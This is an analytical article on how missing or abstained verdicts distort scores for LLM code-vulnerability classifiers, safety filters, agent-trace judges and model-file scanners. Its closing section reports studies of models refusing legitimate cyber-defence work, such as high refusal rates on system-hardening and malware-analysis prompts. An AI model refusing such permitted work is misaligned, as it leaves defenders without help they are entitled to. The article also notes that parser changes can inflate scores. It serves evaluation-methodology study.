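A developer could exploit this with a small change to the parser. If the parser recorded every UNKNOWN as SAFE, Falcon's effective F1 under self-consistency would rise from 0.073 to 0.304, because coverage would become 100%. Falcon would find no more vulnerabilities than before, and 2,290 vulnerable samples would now be labeled SAFE. Recording every UNKNOWN as VULNERABLE would raise effective F1 even further, to 0.661.

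The argument for effective F1 is that a model can score well on the samples it answers but leave too much code unjudged to be useful. Camarato and colleagues also argue that abstaining on vulnerable code has consequences similar to those of a miss. These are good reasons to penalise abstention, but not to penalise it twice. If an abstention is about as bad as a miss, F1 with abstentions counted as misses already penalises it correctly. If the concern is a high score on a small answered subset, multiplying answered-only F1 by coverage is the natural remedy, and it counts each abstention once.

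On that single-count version, Falcon scores 0.438 with chain-of-thought and 0.156 with self-consistency. Chain-of-thought also stays ahead for the other four models, so the double count did not create its lead. The double count did exaggerate the lead, since Falcon's chain-of-thought score is 2.8 times its self-consistency score on the single-count version and 5.2 times on effective F1.

Camarato and colleagues present effective F1 as a consistent way to compare configurations, not as a complete model of deployment costs. They note that a team may send abstentions to another analyser or a person, whereas false negatives may go unnoticed, and that teams may weigh the outcomes differently. This caveat matters a great deal for a team with a fallback, because for that team an abstention on vulnerable code is better than a miss, but effective F1 ranks it as worse.

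### An accuracy figure that leaves out unjudged safe code

PromptAudit has an unusual definition of accuracy as well:

(TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN + NV)

Among samples with no verdict, the denominator includes the vulnerable ones but omits the safe ones. Camarato and colleagues explain that an unresolved reply on safe code is a failure to follow the output format, not a committed classification, and that it lowers coverage and effective F1. But the denominator still includes unresolved replies on vulnerable code, which can have the same cause.

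For Falcon, the formula gives an accuracy of 43.0% with chain-of-thought and 20.2% with self-consistency, but correct verdicts made up only 37.1% and 12.5% of all samples. A tool that correctly flagged all 3,037 vulnerable samples and never gave a verdict on safe code would have an accuracy of 100%, even though it judged only half of the samples. Anyone comparing PromptAudit's accuracy figures with those of another study should first recompute them from the counts.

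### Reading every abstention as VULNERABLE

This convention suits a pipeline that fails closed, blocking everything without a SAFE verdict. Precision is then the share of blocked code that is really vulnerable, which is useful to a team. F1 is harder to interpret. Under this convention, Falcon with self-consistency flags 5,880 of the 6,074 samples (97%) and gets an F1 of 0.661, the highest in the Falcon table.

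A program that flagged everything without reading any code would score slightly more. If a share p of the samples is vulnerable, flagging them all gives a precision of p and a recall of 1, so F1 is 2p / (1 + p). In a balanced set, where p is one half, F1 is 0.667. The more often a classifier abstains, the closer this convention moves its score to 0.667, however accurate its actual verdicts are. The best F1 score that Camarato and colleagues report for their 25 combinations is also below 0.667, at 0.627 for CodeLlama with the zero-shot prompt.

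Counting abstentions as VULNERABLE no longer favors the classifier in ordinary code, where few functions are vulnerable. *From Lab to Reality* tested detectors on 13,326 functions from Linux and Chromium, 263 (2%) of them vulnerable. One detector, a version of LineVul, caught every vulnerable function by flagging almost everything, and its F1 was 3.9%. A score that counts abstentions as VULNERABLE therefore means little unless it is reported with the score for flagging everything.

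*From Lab to Reality* reports "conservative" scores that count each unreadable reply from a language model as an error, so an unreadable reply about a safe function becomes a false alarm. When nearly all functions are safe, this rule can dominate the score. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B under chain-of-thought, it cut F1 from 8.2% on the readable replies alone to 3.0%. The share of CVEs in which the model caught at least one vulnerable function, a measure that leaves out safe functions, fell only from 15.5% to 14.5%.

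The published figures allow an estimate of how many replies were unreadable. A 14.5% detection rate over 200 CVEs means the model found at least 29 vulnerable functions. For F1 to fall from 8.21% to 3.04% with that many true positives, the conservative rule must have added at least about 1,200 errors. Since the set has only 263 vulnerable functions, most of these errors must be unreadable replies about safe code. Counting those replies as SAFE would have made them correct.

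### Safety filters with a third answer

The same problem comes up in evaluations of safety filters, which are models that read a chatbot's reply and label it safe or unsafe. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, tested seven of them on 35,508 replies to Chinese prompts written to get past a chatbot's safeguards. Their scoring has separate rules for different kinds of missing verdict:

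- If the reference label for a reply is "disputed", the reply drops out of the scores.
- If a filter's output doesn't correspond to any label, that output drops out too, and the results show how many outputs remain.
- If a filter itself answers "disputed", the researchers score it twice, once reading the answer as safe and once as unsafe.

The third rule applied to Qwen3Guard, a filter that can return an in-between label.

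| Reading of Qwen3Guard's "disputed" | Recall | False alarm rate | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 45.4% | 6.8% | 83.6% | 52.6% |
| Unsafe | 60.2% | 14.9% | 80.1% | 54.8% |

Given the class sizes, these rates imply that counting "disputed" as unsafe caught about 1,040 more unsafe replies and raised about 2,270 more false alarms. F1 rose and accuracy fell. The choice of reading also changes the ranking. A rival filter, MD-Judge, scored 52.7%, just above Qwen3Guard on the first reading and below it on the second. Reporting both rows lets readers choose, since they may know whether a human will review the disputed cases.

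Dropping unreadable outputs is a weaker policy, but the published counts let readers put an upper limit on the resulting error. NeMo Guard, the filter with the most unreadable outputs, lost 594 of 35,043 scorable replies (1.7%), and its recall on the rest was 25.7%. If all 594 had been unsafe replies, counting them as misses would lower recall only to about 23.5%. Readers could not calculate this worst case without the number of dropped outputs, so Yang and colleagues recommend that reports on safety judges state the share of outputs that could be mapped to a label and how the "disputed" ones were read, along with recall, precision and the false alarm rate.

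The chatbots under test also returned three empty replies, which Yang and colleagues labelled safe because an empty reply gives no harmful help. This makes sense for a chatbot, but the same rule would be a mistake for a vulnerability classifier, because an empty reply about flawed code leaves the flaw in place.

### Crediting only correct decisions

Wang and Gao (2026), in *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security*, evaluated models that use the record of an AI agent's actions to judge whether the agent behaved unsafely. They calculated precision, recall, F1 and accuracy on valid judgments only. They also reported coverage and what they call correct-decision yield, the share of all records that received a correct judgment.

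Yield shows when a high accuracy rests on few answers. On ATBench500, a set of 500 records, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest accuracy of the five judges, 98.7%. But it returned a valid judgment on only 151 records, so its yield was 29.8%. JEV, a model that returns choices and scores instead of free text, had a lower accuracy of 93.5% but a yield of 91.8%.

Yield is accuracy computed over all records, including those without a verdict, so like accuracy it can be misleading when one class is much larger. In MCPHunt, another of the test sets, 2,818 of the 3,615 records are safe, so calling every record safe would give a yield of 78.0%. Qwen3-Next reached 78.4% while catching 103 of the 797 unsafe records. JEV caught 531 of them but had a lower yield, 75.7%, because it raised many more false alarms. For code, where vulnerable functions are even rarer, yield should be reported with recall over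 all vulnerable functions.

### When the judge is the one that fails

Many evaluations use one language model to grade another, so a score can be missing because the grader failed or because the model under test gave no answer. *LED-BENCH* (2026), a test of how well models understand engineering drawings, treats these cases differently. A model that gives no final answer scores 0 on that question. Three judges grade each answer, and the majority decides. If only two return a valid vote, they must agree. If the judges reach no result, *LED-BENCH* excludes the question from the denominator for that run.

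This division is fair to the model under test, which shouldn't lose marks for a fault in the grading, but it also makes the denominator depend on the grader, which can go unnoticed. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a study of safety training for a Portuguese-language model, used Claude to grade test conversations. Claude refused to grade two of the six safety items, whatever the model under test had replied. The software averaged the remaining four, and the original report didn't show that two were missing. The researchers then added the number of graded items and a count of the judge's refusals to their report, and they recommend recording refusals item by item.

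An evaluation can also record failures separately from wrong answers and still penalise them in the total. *Benchy* (2026), a proposed standard format for AI benchmarks, stores a score of 0 for a valid answer that is completely wrong, and an empty score for an answer in the wrong format or a failed call. All three add 0 to the total and stay in the denominator. Because empty scores are stored differently from zeros, someone who disagrees with this convention can find them and recompute the result.

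It is also useful to record the cause of each abstention. *JudgeSense* (2026) examined how the wording of a prompt changes the decisions of AI judges. In one test on medical search results, 1,000 calls to Claude Sonnet produced 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 malformed replies. If refusals are counted as format errors, the error rate is 41.7%. Among the 751 calls that the model did not refuse, it is 22.4%. A better parser might recover verdicts from some of the malformed replies, but not from the refusals.

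### Factual questions, and questions with no answer

Tests of factual knowledge often treat a declined question more leniently than a wrong answer. *OpenHuEval* (2025), which tests models on knowledge specific to Hungary, borrows its scoring from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. A judge model marks a reply "correct" if it contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it, "incorrect" if it contradicts the reference answer, and "not attempted" if it omits some of the reference answer without contradicting it. The "not attempted" group therefore includes incomplete answers as well as open admissions of ignorance.

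If c answers are correct, i are incorrect and n questions are not attempted, the fraction correct is c / (c + i + n) over all questions and c / (c + i) over attempted ones. The final F-score is the harmonic mean of these two fractions, 2c / (2c + 2i + n), so a wrong answer adds twice as much to the denominator as a question not attempted. Unlike the F1 used for vulnerabilities, this score counts all correct answers equally, whatever their class.

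The formula gives Falcon's verdicts a score of 0.430 with chain-of-thought and 0.201 with self-consistency. It penalizes an abstention less than an error, as a team with a fallback would, but it still rewards guessing when there are only two labels. Replacing an abstention with a coin flip always adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, adds 1 to the numerator. Adding 1 to both parts of a fraction below 1 makes it larger, so flipping a coin whenever the classifier is unsure would raise its expected score. Removing that incentive requires a rule that subtracts points for errors.

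All of these conventions assume that every input has a right answer and that an abstention fails to give it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption by combining 20 datasets in which some questions cannot be answered as asked, such as how much of a drug to give a dog when the dose depends on its weight and the question doesn't state it. Each question has a label for whether the model should abstain. Recall is the share of the questions where it should abstain on which it did, and precision is the share of its abstentions that were appropriate. The benchmark scores the correctness of the other answers separately.

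Scoring code classifiers this way would require a third label, for functions whose safety depends on code the model cannot see. A reviewer would have to mark the undecidable samples in PromptAudit. Until a test set has such labels, a high abstention rate might reflect poor formatting or good judgment, and no formula can distinguish the two.

### The smallest table that is enough

To apply any of the conventions for two-label classifiers, a reader needs six counts: the number of flagged, passed and unjudged inputs in each true class. An F1 score and a coverage figure are not enough, because they don't show how the abstentions divide between vulnerable and safe code. Camarato and colleagues publish all six counts. Wang and Gao publish four, and readers can calculate the other two from the class sizes and class-wise coverage they also report. Here are the results for three of their judges on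 ATBench500, in a layout that would also work for vulnerable and safe code.

| Judge | Unsafe: flagged | Unsafe: passed | Unsafe: no verdict | Safe: flagged | Safe: passed | Safe: no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 241 | 2 | 7 | 30 | 218 | 2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 140 | 41 | 69 | 5 | 232 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14 | 2 | 234 | 0 | 135 | 115 |

JEV and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have nearly equal F1 scores on the records they each answered, at 0.938 and 0.933. Counting unsafe records without a verdict as misses lowers JEV's F1 to 0.925 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's to 0.106, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro flagged only 14 of the 250 unsafe records.

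## Are the unjudged inputs like the judged ones?

The unjudged inputs often differ from the judged ones. In two security benchmarks from 2026, some tools failed to give verdicts mainly on dangerous inputs, so their published scores are based on an unusually harmless sample. ModelScan reached a verdict on 69% of benign model files but only 31% of malicious ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, used as a judge of agent behaviour, gave verdicts on 54% of the safe records in one test set and 6% of the unsafe ones. In PromptAudit, however, models failed to give verdicts on vulnerable and patched code at almost the same rate, though this may be because of how the test set pairs its samples. It is much less clear whether complicated code causes abstention, because hardly anyone has measured it.

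### How missing verdicts distort the scores

The imaginary classifier answered on all 100 functions, of which 20 were vulnerable. It found 14 vulnerabilities, missed 6 and raised 8 false alarms. Suppose some of those verdicts go missing and an evaluator scores only the rest.

| Verdicts that go missing | Found | Missed | False alarms | Correctly passed | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
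| None | 14 | 6 | 8 | 72 | 70% | 64% | 86% |
| Half of all verdicts, at random | 7 | 3 | 4 | 36 | 70% | 64% | 86% |
| Half of those on vulnerable code, at random | 7 | 3 | 8 | 72 | 70% | 47% | 88% |
| Half of those on vulnerable code, including most of the misses | 9 | 1 | 8 | 72 | 90% | 53% | 90% |

If half of all verdicts are lost at random, the team finds half as many vulnerabilities, but the scores stay the same and still describe the classifier correctly.

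In the third row, abstention depends on the true label. Recall is still right, because the 10 vulnerable functions with a verdict are a fair sample of the 20. Precision and accuracy change because vulnerable code makes up 10 of 90 judged functions instead of 20 of 100.

In the last row, abstention also depends on difficulty, since the lost verdicts include 5 of the 6 misses but only 5 of the 14 detections. Recall rises to 90%, even though the classifier finds 5 fewer vulnerabilities than it did when it answered everything.

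In both of the last two rows, class-wise coverage is 50% for vulnerable code and 100% for safe code. An evaluator can therefore use it to detect that abstention depends on the label, but not that it depends on difficulty. To detect dependence on difficulty, the evaluator needs to know what the classifier would have answered on the inputs where it abstained.

### Scanners that stop on malicious files

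The ModelScan result comes from a benchmark by Lan and colleagues at eBay. They tested three scanners, ModelScan, ModelAudit and Fickling, which use fixed analysis rather than a language model. The files were mostly in Pickle, a Python format for saving objects, or in the PyTorch format built on it. Loading a Pickle file can run code, so an attacker can hide malicious code in what looks like an ordinary AI model.

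The researchers made 170 synthetic files and grouped them into 145 families, so that renamed copies of one file would not count as separate evidence. Of these families, 70 were malicious, 65 were benign and 10 were damaged files with no security label. Each scanner ran on every file, and each result went into one of six categories:

- *detected*, if the scanner finished and found a security problem;
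- *clean*, if it finished and found none;
- *not applicable*, if it did not support the format;
- *scan incomplete*, if it reached no definite judgment;
- *scanner error*, if the scanner crashed or its output was unreadable;
- *non-security finding*, if it reported something unrelated to the security question.

ModelScan reached a definite judgment on 46.2% of all families and 49.6% of the labelled ones. These rates were 93.1% and 100% for ModelAudit, and 75.9% and 81.5% for Fickling. Unlike the rates, the published counts show which families went unjudged.

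| Scanner | Malicious: flagged | Malicious: passed | Malicious: no verdict | Benign: flagged | Benign: passed | Benign: no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 22 | 0 | 48 | 0 | 45 | 20 |
| ModelAudit | 70 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 5 | 0 |
| Fickling | 60 | 0 | 10 | 50 | 0 | 15 |

ModelScan's perfect F1 was calculated on the 67 labelled families it judged, of which 22 (33%) were malicious. Of the 68 labelled families it left unfinished, 48 (71%) were malicious. If each unfinished malicious family counts as a miss, its F1 falls from 1 to 0.48.

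An unfinished scan was therefore a warning sign in itself. Blocking every file that ModelScan flagged or could not finish scanning would have stopped all 70 malicious families and 20 benign ones. ModelAudit also caught all 70 malicious families, but it flagged 60 benign ones.

Lan and colleagues do not explain why ModelScan stopped. Its 60-second time limit is an unlikely cause. More than half of the families ended without a judgment, but 95% of ModelScan's runs took no longer than about 16 seconds, so timeouts could account for only a few of those families.

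ModelScan did not finish scanning 48 malicious families and 20 benign ones. The other two scanners, ModelAudit and Fickling, both flagged all 48 malicious families. However, ModelAudit also flagged all 20 benign families, and Fickling flagged every benign family whose format it supported. Using ModelAudit as a fallback for ModelScan would therefore have given the same result as blocking every unfinished scan.

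Lan and colleagues counted these warnings as false alarms because the files did nothing harmful. The warnings may still be correct by the scanners' own standards. The files contained custom code for rebuilding objects, which could be dangerous in another file, and a cautious team might want a warning about any such code.

They also caution against using the figures to estimate real-world performance, because they built the files themselves and chose the mix of types for diagnosis. ModelScan might finish scanning a much larger or smaller share of the malicious files that attackers upload.

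### Judges that lose their verdicts on unsafe behaviour

Wang and Gao found a similar pattern in language models. They asked five judges to assess 5,219 traces from four test sets. Each trace records a user's request, an AI agent's actions and the results. Each judge rated the risk from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as unsafe.

Every judge except JEV wrote a JSON record with an explanation and supporting evidence. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave verdicts on at least 99% of the traces in each class of every test set. The coverage of the other judges is below, with unsafe traces first and safe traces second.

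| Test set | Traces | JEV | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 564 | 99.0% / 100.0% | 97.0% / 99.2% | 50.7% / 78.6% | 87.6% / 97.7% |
| ATBench500 | 500 | 97.2% / 99.2% | 72.4% / 94.8% | 6.4% / 54.0% | 68.4% / 96.0% |
| TraceSafe | 540 | 96.3% / 94.4% | 80.7% / 96.7% | 13.7% / 52.2% | 82.6% / 95.6% |
| MCPHunt | 3,615 | 96.5% / 93.9% | 90.5% / 97.8% | 22.6% / 78.1% | 94.0% / 98.1% |

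GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3-Next all had lower coverage of unsafe traces than of safe ones in all four test sets. JEV's gaps were small, and sometimes its coverage was higher for unsafe traces. Much of this difference is not visible in overall coverage. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3-Next each judged 94.4% of all traces, but on ATBench500 they failed to judge more than a quarter of the unsafe ones.

The effect on accuracy is easiest to see for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on ATBench500. Half of the full set is safe, so a program that called every trace safe would score 50%. On the 151 traces that DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged, the same program would score 89.4%, because 135 of them are safe. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 98.7% accuracy on those traces is therefore less impressive than it looks. Weighting the two classes equally lowers it to 93.8%, but applying that figure to the full set assumes that the 16 unsafe traces it judged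 resemble the 234 it did not.

Wang and Gao do not report why the outputs were missing. One possible cause is that unsafe verdicts took more text, which gave the judge more chances to run out of tokens or break the JSON format. In their prompt, Wang and Gao asked for supporting quotations when a judge found unsafe behaviour but allowed an empty evidence list when it found no risk. Safety filters might also have blocked some unsafe material.

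If unsafe verdicts were harder to write, the missing outputs would include many correct detections, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's recall on the traces it judged could be too low rather than too high. False alarms would be missing too, which is consistent with the model raising only 7 in 2,686 verdicts on safe traces. But a judge that was reluctant to call anything unsafe would also produce few false alarms, so the counts don't distinguish between the two explanations.

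### Comparing two judges on the same traces

Wang and Gao compared JEV and GLM-5.2 on only the 4,709 traces that both judges answered, which is one way to make a comparison fairer. Averaged over the four test sets, F1 was 76.8% for JEV and 74.1% for GLM-5.2.

A bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing traces and recalculates the difference each time, gave a 95% interval of 0.5 to 4.8 points for JEV's average lead of 2.7 points. Results differed widely between test sets. JEV led by 14.2 points on MCPHunt and 8.6 on ATBench500, but trailed by 5.0 on R-Judge and 7.1 on TraceSafe.

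Scoring both judges on the same traces prevents either from gaining an advantage by answering an easier set. But the set is still selected, because a trace drops out whenever either judge fails to give a verdict. On ATBench500, the comparison left out 89 traces, and JEV had given a verdict on 80 of them. A team using JEV would get those 80 verdicts, right or wrong, and a team using GLM-5.2 would get none, but the scores don't reflect this difference.

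The common set also depends on which judges take part. Adding DeepSeek-V4-Pro would reduce the ATBench500 comparison to at most 151 traces, of which no more than 16 are unsafe. Every judge might do well on those unsafe traces if they happened to be obvious. Wang and Gao acknowledge that comparing common traces does not remove the selection bias.

*JudgeSense*, the study of how rewording a prompt changes AI judges' decisions, compares judges on the items that all of them answered under both wordings. It also reports a worst-case score that counts every refusal as a disagreement between the two wordings.

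### How far off could the recall be?

A worst case and a best case can be calculated for recall as well. Suppose a judge gave verdicts on a share *c* of the unsafe traces and caught a share *r* of those. Let *q* be the share of the remaining unsafe traces that it would have caught if it had answered. Then:

recall on all unsafe traces = *c* × *r* + (1 − *c*) × *q*

For DeepSeek-V4-Pro on ATBench500, *c* is 16/250 (6.4%) and the reported recall *r* is 14/16 (87.5%). Because *q* is unknown, recall on the full set could be anywhere from 14/250 (5.6%), if the judge would have missed all 234 unjudged traces, to 248/250 (99.2%), if it would have caught them all.

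The same calculation for safe traces gives the lowest and highest possible false alarm rates.

| Judge on ATBench500 | Reported recall | Possible recall | Possible false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 99.2% | 96.4% to 99.2% | 12.0% to 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 92.7% | 92.0% to 92.8% | 78.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.3% | 56.0% to 83.6% | 2.0% to 7.2% |
| Qwen3-Next | 33.9% | 23.2% to 54.8% | 0.4% to 4.4% |
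| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 87.5% | 5.6% to 99.2% | 0.0% to 46.0% |

The width of each recall range equals the share of unsafe traces without a verdict, so a few missing verdicts can change recall only slightly, whatever caused them. Some comparisons hold even when many verdicts are missing. JEV's lowest possible recall is higher than GLM-5.2's highest, so JEV would have better recall on this test set even if GLM-5.2 had caught every unsafe trace it failed to judge. GLM-5.2 would have fewer false alarms than JEV however the missing verdicts turned out. The recall ranges of JEV and DeepSeek-V4-Pro overlap, so either could have the higher recall.

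For 14 detections in 16 traces, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 97%. That range accounts for chance in a small sample, but it is valid only if the 16 traces were drawn at random from the full 250. The class-wise coverage gives good reason to doubt that they were.

A researcher can narrow the bounds by stating an assumption about *q*. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have caught the unjudged unsafe traces at half the rate it caught the judged ones, its recall would be about 47%. It is better to recover the missing verdicts, for example by repairing broken JSON or rerunning the judge with a higher token limit, because each recovered verdict narrows the bounds without an assumption.

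These bounds apply to what the judge would have done if it had answered every time. Its actual results are certain, and a team with no fallback would have caught only 14 of the 250 unsafe traces.

### Equal abstention on vulnerable and patched code

In PromptAudit, by contrast, the counts from Camarato and colleagues show that abstention rates on vulnerable and safe samples differed by at most 3.0 percentage points in all 25 combinations of model and prompt. Under self-consistency, Falcon gave no verdict on 75.4% of vulnerable samples and 76.5% of safe ones. Under chain-of-thought, it gave no verdict on 835 samples in each class.

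The test set may explain much of this. Its vulnerable and safe samples are versions of the same files, so they mostly share a language, length and subject. If a long PHP file leads Falcon to produce a rambling answer, the other version of that file probably will too. A dataset of unrelated vulnerable and safe functions might show a large gap between the classes, because the two could differ in many ways besides the flaw.

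Per-sample results could test this explanation. If Falcon failed to return verdicts independently on the two halves of each pair under self-consistency, it would return no verdict for either half in about 58% of pairs. If the code that the two halves share determined the outcome, the figure would be close to 75%. Camarato and colleagues publish only totals for each class, which cannot distinguish these cases.

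Other explanations are plausible. The models could barely tell vulnerable code from patched code when they answered, so there is little reason to expect them to abstain more on one than the other. The self-consistency figures may also reflect a fault in the experiment, and a fault unrelated to the code would affect both classes equally.

Models may abstain at different rates on two pieces of code even when the code is similar. *Reasoning with LLMs for Zero-Shot Vulnerability Detection* (Zibaeirad, 2025) tested ten models on code from before and after the fixes for 593 vulnerabilities in projects such as the Linux kernel and Mozilla. A "not sure" label covered stated uncertainty, requests for more context and failures to follow the prompt. With chain-of-thought prompting, however, the models averaged nearly the same number of "not sure" results on the vulnerable versions (120.3) as on the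 patched ones (120.9), or about 20% of each.

The averages concealed gaps in both directions. Here are two of the largest.

| Model | Prompt | "Not sure" on vulnerable code | "Not sure" on patched code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Chain-of-thought | 146 (24.6%) | 90 (15.2%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | Think & Verify | 76 (12.8%) | 134 (22.6%) |

Think & Verify prompts a model to check its own findings and state its confidence. Confirming that patched code was safe may have been harder for DeepSeek-R1 than identifying a flaw, but this is speculation. Zibaeirad also describes the patched half as a separate task, verifying a fix, so differences in how the models approached the task could contribute to the gaps.

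Even where abstention is equal across classes, it may depend on difficulty within each class. Falcon's recall under self-consistency was 87.7% on the vulnerable samples it judged. On all 3,037 vulnerable samples, its recall could be anywhere from 21.6% to 97.0%. The equal abstention rates rule out a large distortion in the mix of classes, but they do not narrow this range.

### Does complicated code cause abstention?

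PromptAudit does not break down abstention by the length, language or complexity of the code sample, so it does not test the plausible idea that models abstain more when the code is long or hard to follow. Camarato and colleagues attribute some of the missing verdicts to complex prompts, but that concerns the instructions rather than the code.

Zibaeirad makes the claim about code more directly, writing that "not sure" results typically occur with complex interactions between components or subtle security patterns. But the published breakdown by code structure gives only accuracy, not the rate of "not sure" answers. For CodeLlama 34B with the Think prompt, which asks for structured reasoning, accuracy on vulnerable code was 63.0% for single functions, 74.8% for several functions in one file and 72.4% for code across several files. A "not sure" counts as incorrect here, so a steep rise in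 such answers on multi-file code should have lowered accuracy. However, the single-function group had only 27 samples, and other models may have behaved differently.

The best evidence on length comes from agent traces, not code. Wang and Gao compared F1 and speed across traces grouped by length. They included only the 4,982 traces that JEV judged, so the comparison cannot show whether JEV failed more often on long inputs. Of the 237 traces that JEV did not judge, 200 came from MCPHunt, which has the longest traces.

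But the sample counts show how often GLM-5.2 failed in each group. The table also gives the number of failures to expect if GLM-5.2's failure rate depended only on which test set a trace came from.

| Input tokens | Traces that JEV judged | No verdict from GLM-5.2 | Share | Expected from the mix of test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | 926 | 16 | 1.7% | 29 |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 1,970 | 97 | 4.9% | 137 |
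| 4,000 to 8,000 | 1,478 | 109 | 7.4% | 82 |
| 8,000 or more | 608 | 51 | 8.4% | 25 |

GLM-5.2 failed about five times as often on the longest inputs as on the shortest. The mix of test sets does not explain this, since the shortest group had about half the failures expected from that mix and the longest had twice as many as expected. GLM-5.2 also took longer on long inputs, with a median of 42 seconds against 27, so it may have written more and been more likely to reach a limit.

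This evidence for an effect of length has important gaps. Long traces may more often be unsafe, and GLM-5.2 lost more verdicts on unsafe traces whatever their source. The published counts cannot rule out this explanation because they do not give the share of unsafe traces in each length group. When length is measured in steps instead of tokens, there is no steady trend, and the failure rates from the shortest group to the longest are 2.8%, 7.3%, 4.9% and 6.1%. The pattern is also much weaker for Qwen3-Next, which failed on 5.2% of traces under 2,000 tokens, 4.2% of those from 2,000 to 4,000 and 7.1% of longer ones.

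### When the input does not fit

An input can also go unjudged because it is too long for the model's context window, which is the number of tokens the model can handle at once, including the prompt and the reply. Basic (2026), in *Towards Behavior Tree-Guided Vulnerability Detection with Lightweight LLMs*, measured how many of 260 Java samples fit in windows of different sizes. The samples were in three forms: ordinary source code, a syntax tree that spells out every element of the code, and a behaviour tree that compactly outlines its conditions and actions.

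| Context window | Source code | Syntax tree | Behaviour tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 260 | 86 | 260 |
| 8,192 tokens | 260 | 156 | 260 |
| 16,384 tokens | 260 | 222 | 260 |

With syntax trees, coverage could not exceed 33% in the smallest window or 85% in the largest. Basic's use of syntax trees caused this limit, since every sample fit as ordinary source code. The experiment does not show whether the model was less likely to give a verdict on longer samples. Its scoring has no separate category for replies without a verdict.

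Some systems don't abstain when an input is too long, but cut off the excess and have the model judge what remains. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a study of common mistakes in research on language models and security, examined 15 papers on vulnerability detection. Eight used at least one model with a context of 512 tokens or less, and many vulnerable functions in the datasets were longer than that. Such a model can have 100% coverage without receiving the line that contains the flaw, and neither the verdict nor the coverage figure would show that code was missing.

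### Evidence about errors is not evidence about abstention

More researchers have studied how length affects wrong answers, and their results conflict. *SecVulEval* (2025), a benchmark of C and C++ code, compared the vulnerable functions each model detected with those it missed. Every model did significantly better on shorter functions. *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (2025) reports that models were less likely to detect a vulnerability in a larger file or near the end of a file. In contrast, *SoK* (2025), a review of security problems in AI coding tools that includes its own tests, found that detection was better in longer functions. It suggests that the extra context helped more than the added complexity hurt.

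Differences between models may explain some of the conflict. *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation* (2024), a literature review, describes one study in which Llama models raised more false alarms on longer code, while DeepSeek models did the reverse.

None of these results can be used as a measure of abstention. A model might miss more flaws in long files while still giving a verdict every time, as Gemma did when it labelled most of PromptAudit's vulnerable samples SAFE. *SecVulEval* divides vulnerable functions into those a model flagged and those it failed to detect, so any unreadable replies would presumably count as failures to detect. If so, missing verdicts could account for part of an apparent effect of length on judgment.

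A direct test would record the length, language, complexity and true label of each sample, whether the model gave a verdict, and why any verdict was missing. It would then compare coverage across lengths within each class, so that a difference between vulnerable and safe code is not mistaken for an effect of length. Running the same samples with a higher output limit would show how many verdicts were lost to truncation. Researchers could do much of the recording and comparison with existing experiments, since they already have the code and the replies, but they would need to publish results for each sample instead of only totals.

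## When does a model refuse security work on safety grounds?

A model may refuse security work when the request resembles preparation for an attack. Models rarely seem to refuse to label a function SAFE or VULNERABLE. Three frontier models in Cichoń and Dmitruk's test gave a verdict on every pair of functions, so they refused at most occasionally. Models refuse defenders more often when they ask for help analysing malware or checking whether a flaw can be exploited. Developers tightened their safeguards during 2026, as models became better at hacking.

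### Why defence looks like attack

A developer who wants to fix the `strcpy` function and an attacker who wants to exploit it both start by asking whether a long username can overflow the block. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses "find vulnerabilities in my code" as its example of an ambiguous request. The answer could lead to a patch or a break-in, and the model usually can't check who owns the code.

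A model may refuse a request because its developer trained it to turn down certain kinds. A separate program, called a classifier or filter, may also block an exchange that it flags as dangerous.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often two models completed requests for advanced security work, such as bypassing authentication. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its filters on and 2.0% with the filters off, so the model itself declined nearly all of them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less of this work, completed 95.0%. These requests are very different from ordinary code review, so the figures don't indicate how often either model would refuse to label a function.

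The two mechanisms also return different responses to the software that sends the request. The table draws on Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, and The Hacker News (2026) for Claude Fable 5 at its launch in June 2026.

| What happens | What the software receives |
|---|---|
| The model declines | An ordinary text reply |
| Anthropic's classifier stops the reply | A successful response with the stop reason "refusal" and a category such as "cyber" |
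| OpenAI's safeguards block the request | An error with the code `cyber_policy`, sometimes partway through a reply |
| A classifier flags a cybersecurity request to Fable 5 | An answer from another model, Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice of the switch |

A parser can mistake an ordinary text refusal for a verdict. With a keyword search like PromptAudit's, "I can't help find exploitable code" could count as VULNERABLE, and a refusal that recommends a secure coding guide could count as SAFE. The switch to Opus 4.8 does produce a verdict, but an evaluation that attributed that verdict to Fable 5 would be reporting two models' results as one model's.

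### Refusals in a cyber-defence competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study from Scale AI, analysed 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. Student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, all from 2024, so the rates below are not estimates for current models.

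| Prompts | Refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| Sent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| Sent to GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Sent to Llama-3.3-70B | 6.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
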